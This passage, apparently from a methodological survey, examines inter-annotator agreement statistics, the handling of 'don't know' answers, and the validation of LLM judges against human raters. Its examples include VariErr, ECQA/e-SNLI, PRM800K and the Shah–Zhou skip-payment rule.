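| ECQA, gold | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| ECQA, single-task | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| ECQA, multi-task | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI, gold | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| e-SNLI, single-task | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
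| e-SNLI, multi-task | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.01 |

Skew is an obvious suspect, because raters answered "yes" to most questions about the gold e-SNLI explanations. The published figures make it possible to check. Ignoring the small-sample correction, which hardly matters with about 600 answers, the formula for alpha gives

$$D_o = (1 - \alpha) \times 2p(1-p).$$

For label support in the gold e-SNLI explanations, *p* is 0.873 and alpha is 0.06, so two raters disagreed about 0.94 × 0.222 = 21% of the time. The next table applies the same calculation to other figures from the study:

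| Question and explanations | "Yes" answers | Alpha | Pairs of answers that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, supports label: gold | 87.3% | 0.06 | 21% |
| e-SNLI, supports label: single-task | 80.7% | 0.57 | 13% |
| e-SNLI, factually correct: gold | 86.0% | 0.08 | 22% |
| e-SNLI, factually correct: single-task | 75.5% | 0.73 | 10% |
| ECQA, factually correct: gold | 59.3% | −0.03 | 50% |
| ECQA, factually correct: single-task | 44.3% | 0.19 | 40% |

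Skew is only part of the cause, because raters also disagreed more about the gold explanations. If they had disagreed about the correctness of the gold e-SNLI explanations as rarely as they did about the single-task model's, the gold alpha would have been about 0.59. The difference in skew therefore accounts for the fall from 0.73 to 0.59, and the extra disagreement accounts for the rest of the fall to 0.08. On ECQA, skew can't explain the low agreement, because the answers were split 59 to 41. Two raters answering at random in those proportions would have disagreed 48% of the time, and the actual raters disagreed slightly more often.

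Skewed answers do explain some of the other low alpha values. When raters judged whether the multi-task model's e-SNLI explanations added new information, almost nobody answered "yes", so alpha was −0.01 even though raters disagreed only about 2% of the time.

Kunz and colleagues see the low agreement as a sign of problems in the gold explanations, which crowd workers had written with varying care. Such problems cause disagreement when they leave an explanation's quality borderline, since raters can easily agree that nonsense is nonsense. In one ECQA item, about a man named Ludwig who doesn't speak English well, the gold explanation rejects "alien" as the reason by stating "A human being is not an alien". This is true if "alien" means a creature from another planet and false if it means a foreigner. The models' e-SNLI explanations often followed simple patterns, such as "Not all fires are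 large", which are easier to judge. The raters themselves are an unlikely cause, because the same three people used the same form for all the explanations.

When one rater said that a gold e-SNLI explanation did not support its label, another rater agreed only about 18% of the time, compared with 65% for the single-task model's explanations. The average of 87.3% may still fairly summarize how the three raters viewed the whole set, but their answers are too inconsistent to identify which gold explanations are bad.

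### Annotators who reconsidered their own answers

Low agreement can mean that somebody made a mistake or that both answers were reasonable. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by having annotators judge their own earlier work. They built the VariErr dataset from 500 natural language inference items whose original annotators had not all chosen the same label, so the items were harder than average.

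Four annotators, students of computational linguistics and the paper's first author, worked in two rounds:

1. Each gave every item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the pairs for an item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgements.

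In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected this explanation. Another chose contradiction because the text "says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". That annotator later rejected the explanation too, although two of the other three accepted it. All four accepted both explanations for "neutral", which point out that the premise gives no upper limit.

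Overall, annotators failed to confirm 11% of their own pairs (221 of 1,933). Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat a label as an error if nobody who chose it confirmed any of their own explanations for it. By that rule, 129 of the 878 different labels that the items received were errors. They also tried a filter based on peers, which keeps a pair if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. The table shows the effect of each filter on agreement about labels:

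| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Different labels per item | Alpha on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Confirmed by their author | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two peers | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Here alpha gives partial credit when two annotators' sets of labels overlap. The filtering itself produces part of the rise from 0.35 to 0.69, because removing answers that other annotators reject will nearly always raise agreement. The full rise therefore can't be taken as evidence that checking makes annotators more reliable. Suppose three annotators choose entailment and one chooses contradiction. If the other three reject the contradiction, the filter deletes it and leaves three matching labels, although nobody has changed their mind.

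The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of real corrections, because annotators withdrew pairs they had written themselves. However, they could see how many explanations each label had, and some may have given up a defensible answer because it was in the minority. Having the same annotators label new items would show whether the exercise had made them more consistent. The alphas measure agreement on labels, not on whether the explanations make sense for those labels, which is the question closest to label support.

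A label that few people choose can still be correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by the number of times peers had accepted their explanations. Of the 100 lowest, 47 were errors according to the later judgement of the annotators who had written the explanations. When the labels were ranked by how many of 100 crowd workers in an earlier study had chosen them, only 35 of the lowest 100 were errors. A random 100 would have included about 15. The peers had the advantage of reading the explanations, but the comparison suggests that three people who know the reasons for a label can judge it better than 100 people who know only the item.

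### Four sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the same data with a statistical model adapted from psychology and survey research, where researchers have long separated a person's true score from errors in measuring it. In the basic version, the tendency of annotator *i* to label item *j* correctly on occasion *t* is

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

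where $\mu_j$ stands for the item's true label, $\beta_j$ for its difficulty, $\rho_i$ for the annotator's lasting tendencies and $\sigma_{ijt}$ for passing noise. A second version lets the truth itself vary between people by replacing $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own stable reading of the item.

The claim "The ferry crossing was quick" could produce all four kinds of variation. It is hard for everyone to judge because "quick" has no fixed threshold ($\beta_j$). One annotator may be reluctant to call any claim "supported" ($\rho_i$), and a tired one may misread the arrival time ($\sigma_{ijt}$). Two others may disagree every time they see the claim because one takes "quick" to mean under an hour and the other under half an hour ($\delta_{ij}$).

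Chew and colleagues first assumed that the only correct label for each item was the one whose explanations received the most approval. Error rates varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). The odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items, but much of this effect follows from the definitions, because the researchers called an item ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one label valid, and the analysis counts only one of those labels as correct.

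They then counted as errors only the pairs that annotators rejected when they reread their own work. Annotators now differed greatly in how often they rejected their own answers (1.19), but the rejection rate hardly differed between items (0.05).

The last analysis modelled whether each judge accepted each pair, and divided the variation among four sources:

| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
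|---|---|---|
| The judge's strictness | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The match between a particular author and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| The author of the pair | 0.02 | 1% |

A typical judge accepted a typical pair about 90% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient 97% of the time. Acceptance depended heavily on who judged an explanation and hardly at all on who wrote it. If a study divides its explanations among annotators so that only one judges each, a low score could therefore reflect a strict judge rather than a bad model.

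Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better than one shared truth, but the table only partly supports this. By their criteria, individual truths should make the variance for authors and for author-judge matches much larger than the variance for items, and it is much smaller. Differences in strictness are also weak evidence of different truths, since two judges can understand an item in the same way and still set different standards for what "makes sense". The author-judge matches are the best evidence of shared readings, but in 4 of the 16 combinations people judge their own work, and a tendency to approve it would have the same effect.

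The evidence for passing noise is weaker still. The two "occasions" in the first analysis are two definitions of an error applied to the same answers, rather than separate sessions, so differences between them can't measure tiredness or distraction. Under one definition, an annotation with the wrong label counts as correct if the annotator later rejected the explanation. The sizes of the annotator effects are also very uncertain because there were only four annotators and one task. Chew and colleagues call for designs with more raters and repeated judgements.

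### Error or legitimate variation?

Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators as error. They assume that each item has one right answer and that anyone who gives another has misread the text, misunderstood the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Others, including Weber-Genzel and colleagues, argue that some items have several defensible answers, and call the resulting disagreement *human label variation*. They accept that errors also occur, but think a majority vote can discard valid answers along with the mistakes.

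One VariErr item shows why a vote would be a poor way to settle disagreements between annotators. The premise is that students of human misery "can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. One annotator chose entailment because savoring something implies delight. Another chose neutral because the students might be delighted or tortured. In the second round, two annotators accepted only the first explanation and two accepted only the second. Longer instructions would resolve this only if they dictated the meaning of "savor", and the agreement would then reflect the rule rather than how readers understand the sentence.

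Each view implies a different remedy, as Chew and colleagues set out for the main sources of disagreement:

| Source | If there is one right answer | If several answers are legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard items | Clarify the instructions, test doubtful items in advance, and give them less weight | Keep the full spread of answers and collect reasons for them |
| Differences between annotators | Train and screen annotators, and correct for their known biases | Recruit people with varied perspectives, and model their answers separately |
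| Passing noise | Shorten sessions, vary the order of items and remove rushed answers | The same |

Whether to report disagreement or force a single answer depends on the question. If annotators disagree about whether a source gives the number of passengers as 40 or 60, at least one of them has made a mistake. But whether "People dislike rain" is true, or whether an explanation is a good enough reason for its label, depends partly on how a reader understands the words. For those questions, reporting that two of four annotators accepted it is more accurate than forcing a yes or no. Persistent disagreement isn't always legitimate, though, because people can also stick to mistakes. VariErr's test can't detect an annotator who misreads the premise in the same way twice.

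Annotators' written reasons are the most practical help in telling labelling errors from genuine disagreement. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted explanations from VariErr and a similar dataset into eight kinds of reasoning. Annotators had stable preferences. One VariErr annotator chose "neutral" for nearly 60% of labels and another for 44%, and they also favoured different kinds of reasoning. Annotators who agree on a label can still differ about why it is right. Even when all four chose the same label, two of them used the same kind of reasoning only 76% of the time.

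Annotators can also give the same reasoning but choose different labels. In an item from the other dataset, the hypothesis is that an author's hunches about agency management weren't realistic. Two annotators both argued that the text doesn't settle the matter, but one labelled the item "neutral" and the other "contradiction". Their argument supports "neutral", so the disagreement looks more like confusion about what "contradiction" means than a different reading of the text. Clearer instructions could fix it without excluding a legitimate point of view. Without the written reasons, this disagreement would look the same as the one over "savor".

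### Before and after discussion

Annotators often discuss the items they disagree on and settle on a final answer. Agreement measures different things before and after this discussion. If the two annotators in the mostly supported set resolve all eight of their disagreements through discussion, agreement rises to 100% and kappa to 1, however unclear the form was. These figures show only that the annotators finished the discussion. An annotator may have changed an answer because the other pointed out a missed passage, or because the other was more persistent.

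Agreement measured before annotators discuss their ratings is a better guide to what would happen if someone else used the form. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two annotators rated the items independently, and the paper reports their agreement before they settled their differences to produce the final answers. Shen and colleagues report high kappas for signs of unfaithful reasoning, but they calculated them after discussion, so they can't be compared with kappas from independent ratings.

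Discussion can also come before the main work, as training. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters scored a sample, discussed their disagreements and then coded the full set. Their published agreement comes from the sample, so it may understate how consistent they were afterwards. Researchers can check this by having the annotators rate a new batch independently after the discussion. Higher agreement on the new items would show that the discussion had clarified the rating form and not just settled the cases they had discussed.

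The final answers may well be more accurate than either annotator's first attempt, and they are a reasonable reference for later work. But neither agreement figure measures how reliable those answers are, because a different pair might have reached different ones through discussion. To measure that, researchers would need to have a second pair rate and discuss the same items independently of the first pair, then compare the two sets of final answers.

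## "Don't know" judgements

Some rating forms let annotators choose an option such as "don't know", "uncertain", "cannot evaluate" or "N/A" instead of yes or no. Researchers often delete these answers before calculating results. Deleting them can change which of two models seems more truthful and can make annotators appear to agree more than they do.

An annotator's "don't know" expresses the annotator's own doubt, while a model's "I don't know" is part of the text being rated. HalluScore counts the model's "I don't know" as an error but not a hallucination. The label "not enough information" differs from both because it is a definite judgement that the source doesn't settle a claim.

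### Five meanings of one answer

Annotators can mean at least five things by "don't know", and each calls for a different remedy:

| What the annotator means | Ferry example | Question it mainly affects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I lack the knowledge | "Ferries of this class have two engines." | Is the detail true? | Allow a search, or ask a specialist |
| The evidence is insufficient | "The captain was in a hurry." | Is the detail true? | Record it as unverifiable and report the count |
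| The detail is too vague to be true or false | "The crossing went fairly smoothly." | Is the detail true? | Define the term, or record vagueness as a fault |
| I reject the label or the item | The label is "refuted", but the record shows 50 minutes. | Does the explanation support the label? | Add a separate box for disputed labels |
| I want to save effort | Any detail | All three | Shorten sessions, and change what the pay rewards |

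Lack of knowledge and lack of evidence are easy to confuse, since in both cases the annotator can't say whether a detail is true. The difference is whether a better-informed person could answer. An annotator who can't say how many engines the ferry has lacks knowledge, because a marine engineer may know, whereas no expert could work out the captain's mood from a timetable, so there the evidence is missing.

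Chew and colleagues illustrate their types of labelling error with an invented task in which annotators label claims true, false or unverifiable. The correct label for "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" is "false", so "unverifiable" counts as a mistake. In another example, an annotator without medical expertise twice labels a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures "false". "Unverifiable" would also have been wrong, because the evidence exists, and the form has no option for "I don't know enough to judge this". A form for checking truth needs that option as well as "unverifiable".

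Annotators should rarely need to answer "don't know" to the question about the source. If the source doesn't contain a detail, the right answer is "not mentioned", which is a finding about the explanation. An annotator may still be unable to answer if the source is too technical to follow or the explanation is unclear. An earlier question about understandability should catch unclear explanations.

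Vague details are a problem if the form forces annotators to choose an answer. In another invented example from the same paper, two annotators have to say whether the remark "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive. It could be sincere or sarcastic, and each annotator reverses their answer the second time they are asked. A "too vague" option would record this problem. It would also keep a detail like the "fairly smooth" crossing out of the count of false statements, since research couldn't show whether it was true.

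An annotator who disagrees with a label can usually still judge whether an explanation supports it. For example, someone who thinks the ferry claim is clearly supported can judge whether an explanation argues for "refuted". Wiegreffe and colleagues told annotators to accept the given answer, which lets them give a rating even when they disagree with the label. Adding a box for disputed labels also records the disagreement.

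Of the reasons for answering "don't know", the wish to save effort is the hardest to detect, because the answer looks the same as an honest one. Researchers can look for patterns, such as an annotator choosing "don't know" for details that everyone else finds easy, or choosing it more often as a session goes on.

### What studies did with these answers

Weber-Genzel and colleagues offered "I don't know" in both rounds of VariErr, in which four annotators labelled inference items and later judged all the explanations. In the first round, annotators could choose it if none of the three labels seemed suitable, and they did so 331 times. That is about 17% of 2,000 opportunities, if each annotator used it at most once per item. The researchers published these answers but dropped them before the second round. In the second round, annotators chose "I don't know" for only 158 of 7,732 judgements,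 or 2%.

"Don't know" answers fell from 17% in the labelling round to 2% in the second round, when annotators had the easier task of accepting or rejecting a specific argument. In the labelling round, the answer meant that no label fitted, which is closer to rejecting the item than to lacking knowledge. Annotators may also have chosen it to save effort, since every ordinary label required a written explanation. The drop therefore doesn't mean that they had learned more between rounds.

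Those 158 answers still affected the results, because only a "yes" counts as confirming an explanation, so "I don't know" has the same effect as "no". In one item, the premise is that "they" made little effort to convert people in Asia or to expand their territory, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped with both. One annotator labelled this a contradiction and explained, "They did not try to expand their territory." Later the same annotator was unsure whether the explanation made sense. The other three annotators accepted it, but it counts as unconfirmed by the one who wrote it.

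Annotators did not confirm 221 of their own explanations. If they were unsure about their own work as often as about other people's, about 40 of the 221 were "don't know" answers rather than rejections. Chew and colleagues' later model of who accepts whose explanations has a similar ambiguity, because it separates only acceptance from everything else. It used 7,710 of the 7,732 judgements, so it must have included at least 136 "don't know" answers. A judge who often gave that answer would therefore look strict.

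Kunz and colleagues told raters to flag an example as N/A if they disagreed with its label or found it nonsensical, and averaged scores over only the examples that no one flagged. They don't report the number of flags. Raters could plausibly dispute some labels in ECQA. For example, one question asks how someone's views might change after learning about science, and "appreciation of nature" counts as wrong under the official label. A rater who flags an example because they disagree with its label can't rate the explanation's grammar and truth, even though neither depends on the label.

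Excluding disputed labels doesn't necessarily favour either of the two models in that study, because both explained the same items. But "nonsensical" could apply to an explanation as well as to a question. If a rater flagged an example because the explanation was absurd, the exclusion removed one of that model's worst outputs. If the alphas left out the same examples as the averages, the low agreement on gold explanations is also more striking, because raters disagreed that much even without the labels they had rejected.

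In FaithCoT-Bench, two experts labelled reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful. Shen and colleagues also let them choose "Uncertain / Cannot evaluate" when there was insufficient information or the reasoning was ambiguous. Four models answering 378 questions could have produced 1,512 texts, of which 1,183 have a final label. The experts therefore discarded at most 329 texts (22%) as unresolved, and fewer if some outputs were unusable for other reasons.

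The discarded cases matter because the dataset is for testing automatic detectors. A detector that does well on texts two experts could agree on may do much worse on the rest, and users will encounter both kinds. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that people can't see a model's process in its explanation, the experts should also have chosen "cannot evaluate" far more often than they did.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI feedback on proposed US regulations, reports undecided items more openly. One of its authors checked a sample of labels that a model had assigned and agreed with 97 of the 102 that could be decided. The author marked two more "unsure" because the public comments gave no clue about who had written them. One of these comments only asked readers to see an attached file. Readers can therefore calculate that the model was right on 93% to 95% of the 104 items, however those two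 are decided. The check was lenient because the author saw the model's label before judging it.

### A "neutral" label with two definitions

A middle option on a form can look like "don't know" but mean something else. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label steps in model-written solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI used the dataset, PRM800K, which has about 800,000 of these labels, to train a model that scores solutions.

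The paper defines "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it indicates ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading, or is a poor suggestion but technically valid. In the appendix's labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but doesn't bring the solution any closer. In an explanation of the ferry claim, "9:50 is later than 9:00" would be neutral under the appendix's definition, although nobody would doubt it. A misleading step would be neutral only under the main text's definition.

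Neither definition covers a labeller who can't judge the step. Lightman and colleagues separately dropped labels if the labeller had been unable to complete the task. They also gave labellers the correct final answer, partly to help them resolve their misunderstandings. About a quarter of the 1,085,590 labels collected didn't make it into the training data, but that quarter includes labels used only for quality control.

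Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could postpone the decision about how to treat them. They then tried both ways. For each of 500 test problems, the scoring model picked the best of 1,860 solutions, and the researchers checked its final answer. A solution's score was either the product of its steps' scores or the lowest of them:

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
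|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% correct | 77.6% correct |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% correct | 77.8% correct |

The largest difference is four problems out of 500, so the decision hardly mattered for choosing the best of many solutions, where a change in scoring affects all the candidates. It could matter more if researchers reported the percentage of good steps, because every neutral step would then change that percentage directly.

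### Effect on scores

Suppose annotators check 200 details from each of two systems. They find 20 false details in System A's explanations and answer "don't know" for 30. For System B, they find 26 false details and answer "don't know" for 4. The share of false details depends on what happens to the undecided ones:

| Treatment of "don't know" | System A | System B | System with fewer false details |
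|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 20/170 = 11.8% | 26/196 = 13.3% | A |
| Count as true | 20/200 = 10.0% | 26/200 = 13.0% | A |
| Count as false | 50/200 = 25.0% | 30/200 = 15.0% | B |

Dropping "don't know" answers assumes that undecided details are false as often as decided ones. This is unlikely if annotators give up mostly on obscure claims, which a model is also more likely to get wrong. Counting undecided details as false, as Cao and colleagues did with details they couldn't confirm, underrates a model that mentions true but obscure facts.

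It is better to report both extremes. If *N* is the number of details, *F* the number that annotators judged false and *U* the number they left undecided, the true share of false details lies between

$$\frac{F}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{F+U}{N},$$

provided that the other judgements are right. The range is 10% to 25% for System A and 13% to 15% for System B. These ranges overlap, so the ratings don't establish which system is more truthful. If the same share *q* of undecided details is false for both systems, they tie when

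$$20 + 30q = 26 + 4q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{6}{26} \approx 0.23.$$

System B is more truthful if over 23% of the undecided details are false, and System A if fewer are. A reader who knows the subject may be able to judge which is more likely.

The researchers could also send System A's 30 undecided details to a specialist. If at least 11 were false, System A would have at least 31 false details, more than System B's maximum of 30. If no more than 5 were false, System A would have at most 25, fewer than System B's minimum of 26. Checking these 30 details could settle the comparison with much less work than having annotators rate another few hundred. The ranges don't include the usual uncertainty from testing only 200 details, which researchers have to report separately.

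This calculation should include only details that are either true or false. Researchers should list vague details separately, because calling them "possibly false" widens the range even though a specialist couldn't determine whether they are true. Objections to the label shouldn't affect the count.

The same method works for whole explanations. If one false detail makes an explanation fail, "There were 60 passengers and the captain was in a hurry" fails when the passenger count is wrong, even if the rater doesn't know whether the captain was in a hurry. A "don't know" judgement affects the result only if every other detail is true. Researchers can count the explanations that certainly fail, then add those that might fail.

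When several people rate each detail, a study also needs a rule for combining their ratings. If one annotator says "true" and two say "don't know", dropping those two answers lets one person decide. A more cautious rule would require at least two definite answers and otherwise leave the detail undecided.

### Effect on agreement

Suppose two annotators judge whether 100 details are true:

| | Annotator 2: true | Annotator 2: false | Annotator 2: don't know |
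|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: true** | 70 | 3 | 6 |
| **Annotator 1: false** | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| **Annotator 1: don't know** | 6 | 0 | 4 |

If researchers drop every detail that either annotator left undecided, 84 remain, and the annotators agree on 78 of them. Each said "true" for 73 of the 84 and "false" for 11, so Cohen's kappa is

$$P_o = \frac{78}{84} = 0.929, \qquad P_e = \frac{73^2 + 11^2}{84^2} = 0.772, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.929 - 0.772}{1 - 0.772} = 0.69.$$

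If "don't know" is a third category, all 100 details count. The annotators agree on 82, including the 4 that neither could decide, and each has 79 "true", 11 "false" and 10 "don't know" answers:

$$P_o = 0.82, \qquad P_e = 0.79^2 + 0.11^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.646, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} = 0.49.$$

Both figures are correct. The 0.69 measures agreement only on details that both annotators judged, while the 0.49 also reflects their considerable disagreement about which details they could judge. At least one annotator chose "don't know" for 16 details, but both did so for only 4 of these. Kappa is 0.33 when the annotators are compared only on whether they gave a judgement or chose "don't know".

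Reporting only the 0.69 hides this problem, while the 0.49 alone could suggest that the annotators often contradict each other about the facts, which they did for 6 details out of 100. Publishing the 0.69 and the 0.33 together would be most informative, because a low value for each calls for a different fix. A low figure for the decision to answer suggests that the instructions don't make clear when to choose "don't know".

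**Missing answers in alpha.** Krippendorff's alpha can handle blanks, which makes it tempting to enter each "don't know" as a missing answer. The calculation uses only pairs of answers to the same item. If $m_u$ annotators answered item *u*, and $d_u$ is the number of pairs of answers that differ, counting each pair in both directions, the observed disagreement is

$$D_o = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u} \frac{d_u}{m_u - 1},$$

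where *M* is the total number of answers to items that at least two people answered. Dividing by $m_u - 1$ stops items with many answers from having too much influence. An item with a single answer has no pairs and drops out.

With two annotators, one blank therefore removes a detail from the calculation. For the 100 details in the table, alpha is 0.69 if "don't know" is treated as a blank and 0.49 if it is treated as a category, just like kappa. With three annotators, two answers remain after one blank. If both are "true", the detail counts as full agreement, even though the third annotator couldn't decide.

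Leaving out missing ratings does no harm when the gaps have nothing to do with the items. If researchers give each annotator a random half of the details to save money, the pairs that remain are a fair sample. But a "don't know" is rarely a random gap, because annotators tend to skip the details that are hard to judge, and they would probably have disagreed on those details too. Shah and Zhou (2014) likewise note in *Double or Nothing*, a study of how to pay crowd workers who may skip questions, that whether workers skip a question depends on its difficulty. They suggest using the pattern of skips to find the hard questions and send them to experts or to more workers. Entering "don't know" as a blank loses that information.

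### Should the form offer the option at all?

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. One side holds that without it, people who have no opinion will make one up. The other side warns that people who do have an opinion may choose the option as a form of *satisficing*, which means settling for an acceptable answer to avoid the work of finding a good one.

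Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested these ideas with nine experiments in three household surveys. They found that "no opinion" attracted mostly people with less education and people who put little effort into their answers. People also chose it more often later in the survey and when they answered in secret rather than aloud. Leaving the option out did not make the reported attitudes less consistent over time or less responsive to a change in the question. They concluded that the option may not improve the data and may hide some meaningful opinions.

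These findings give reason to watch for "don't know" answers that come from fatigue. Annotators answer privately and often for hours, two of the conditions that made the option more attractive. Shuffling the order of items for each annotator would show whether "don't know" becomes more common late in a session.

The case for leaving out a "don't know" option is weaker for annotation than for opinion surveys. People who have never thought about a policy can still form an honest view when asked, but an annotator who doesn't know how many engines a ferry has can only guess, and a forced guess adds an error that looks exactly like a considered judgement. The question is open again even among survey researchers. *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys* accepts that some people satisfice, but calls for a reassessment of the conventional wisdom since 2002, partly because most polling organisations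 now use online panels.

For polls, Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, would leave out "don't know" only if nearly everyone can be expected to hold a view already. This rule of thumb transfers well to explanations, where it suggests a different choice for each question. Annotators who can see the source can usually tell whether it supports a detail, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, so that question doesn't need the option. The question about factual correctness does, because no annotator knows everything. For the question about whether the explanation supports the label, a box for disputed labels would cover most of the honest reasons for not answering.

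### Paying people to skip

Crowd workers usually earn the same for a guess as for a careful answer, so they have little reason to admit that they don't know. Shah and Zhou proposed a pay rule meant to make skipping worthwhile whenever a worker's confidence falls below a chosen threshold *T*. The researchers hide some questions with known answers among the rest and base a bonus on those alone. Each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, each skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

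With three check questions, a threshold *T* of 50% and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with every right answer. If a worker thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it multiplies their expected bonus by *p*/*T*. Answering therefore raises the expected bonus if *p* is above *T* and lowers it if *p* is below *T*, so workers can expect to earn the most by answering and skipping honestly.

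A yes-or-no question needs a higher threshold, because the more likely of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right. With a threshold of 75%, the bonus starts at about 34 cents and grows by a third with each right answer. If a worker is 60% sure, answering multiplies the expected bonus by 0.6/0.75, or 0.8, so skipping is better.

Losing everything for one mistake sounds excessive, but Shah and Zhou proved that no milder rule meets two modest conditions. One is that the rule rewards skipping below the threshold and answering above it. A worker whose confidence is exactly *T* must then expect the same pay either way, whatever happens on the other questions:

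$$T \cdot f(\text{right}) + (1 - T) \cdot f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip}),$$

where *f* is the bonus. The other condition, which they call "no free lunch", is that workers who get every attempted check question wrong receive no bonus. Take a worker who gets one question wrong and skips another, and so earns nothing. By the equation, that zero is a weighted average of what the worker would have earned by answering the skipped question rightly and wrongly. Since a bonus can't be negative, both amounts must be zero. One wrong answer therefore cancels the bonus even if another answer is right, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of questions. With *f*(wrong) equal to zero, the equation also makes a right answer worth exactly 1/*T* times a skip.

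The rule also discourages workers from skipping everything. With the 80-cent maximum and a threshold of 50%, a worker who skips all three check questions gets 10 cents. Under a rule that adds up separate rewards for each question, the same worker would get 40 cents. With a threshold of 75%, skipping everything pays about 34 cents, which may be too generous, but using ten check questions instead of three would reduce this to under 5 cents.

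Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in photos. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form, 35 could skip questions, and 35 could skip or state how confident they were. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost. When the researchers combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote and counted every question, the final answers were also better in most cases, often with half as many errors or fewer. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from leaving out hard questions.

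The experiment doesn't show whether a "don't know" button helps without the special pay rule, because the ordinary form had neither the button nor the rule. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary, since workers who spend only a few minutes on a task that pays a few cents may not work out the best strategy under an unfamiliar rule.

The theory also assumes that every question has one right answer and that workers know how confident they are. It therefore suits the source question and checkable facts much better than label support, where a careful annotator could lose the whole bonus over a difference of opinion. Even on clear questions, an annotator who is right 95% of the time and answers ten check questions has a 40% chance of losing the bonus.

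Researchers who pay annotators for skipping should still treat "nobody can verify this" as an answer rather than a skip. Otherwise, an annotator who spends ten minutes establishing that no record of the captain's mood exists earns no more than one who never looked. Researchers can avoid this by including some details they know to be unverifiable among the check questions and paying for "unverifiable" as the right answer.

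## Language models as raters checked against people

People can rate only a small share of what models write. The main experiment in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* involved 9,600 explanations, each with several claims to check. Researchers therefore usually have an LLM judge rate everything, while people rate a sample. They accept the judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

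*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, checks its language-model judge against people in a typical way. Six annotators worked in three pairs, and both members of a pair labelled the same 30 responses. Paired annotators agreed on 88.9% of labels (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with individual annotators on 86.7% (kappa 0.71). The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other.

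### What matching human agreement establishes

This comparison shows that replacing one annotator with the judge would make the labels at most slightly less consistent. The result applies only to the kind of text in the sample and to the exact prompt used. Valjakka and colleagues, for example, raised one judge's kappa from 0.31 to 0.78 by changing the rule in its prompt.

Agreement between the judge and the annotators doesn't show that their labels are right, because they can make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 details about the ferry are hallucinated. Ten are obvious, such as "60 passengers", and ten are subtle, such as "stranded" for a ferry that was only delayed. If the judge and both annotators flag only the obvious ones, kappa is 1, but the judge has missed half of the hallucinations. A judge that flagged exactly the 20 hallucinated details would be more accurate, but its kappa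 with each annotator would be only 0.62.

A judge can also have about the same kappa with an annotator as two people have with each other, yet often miss the answers people agree on. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts models' replies to users who disagree with them. One question, with four possible answers, was what happened to the model's original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between judge and annotator and 0.54 between two people, but when both people gave the same answer, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four answers into "kept" and "dropped", so the judge could support conclusions about these broad categories but not the finer ones.

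Adding more judges helps less than it seems because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlations were stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if they ignored these shared errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges matched human agreement but shared about two thirds of their errors. Disagreement between the judges was more informative, because people disagreed about the accuracy of 27% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for the other answers.

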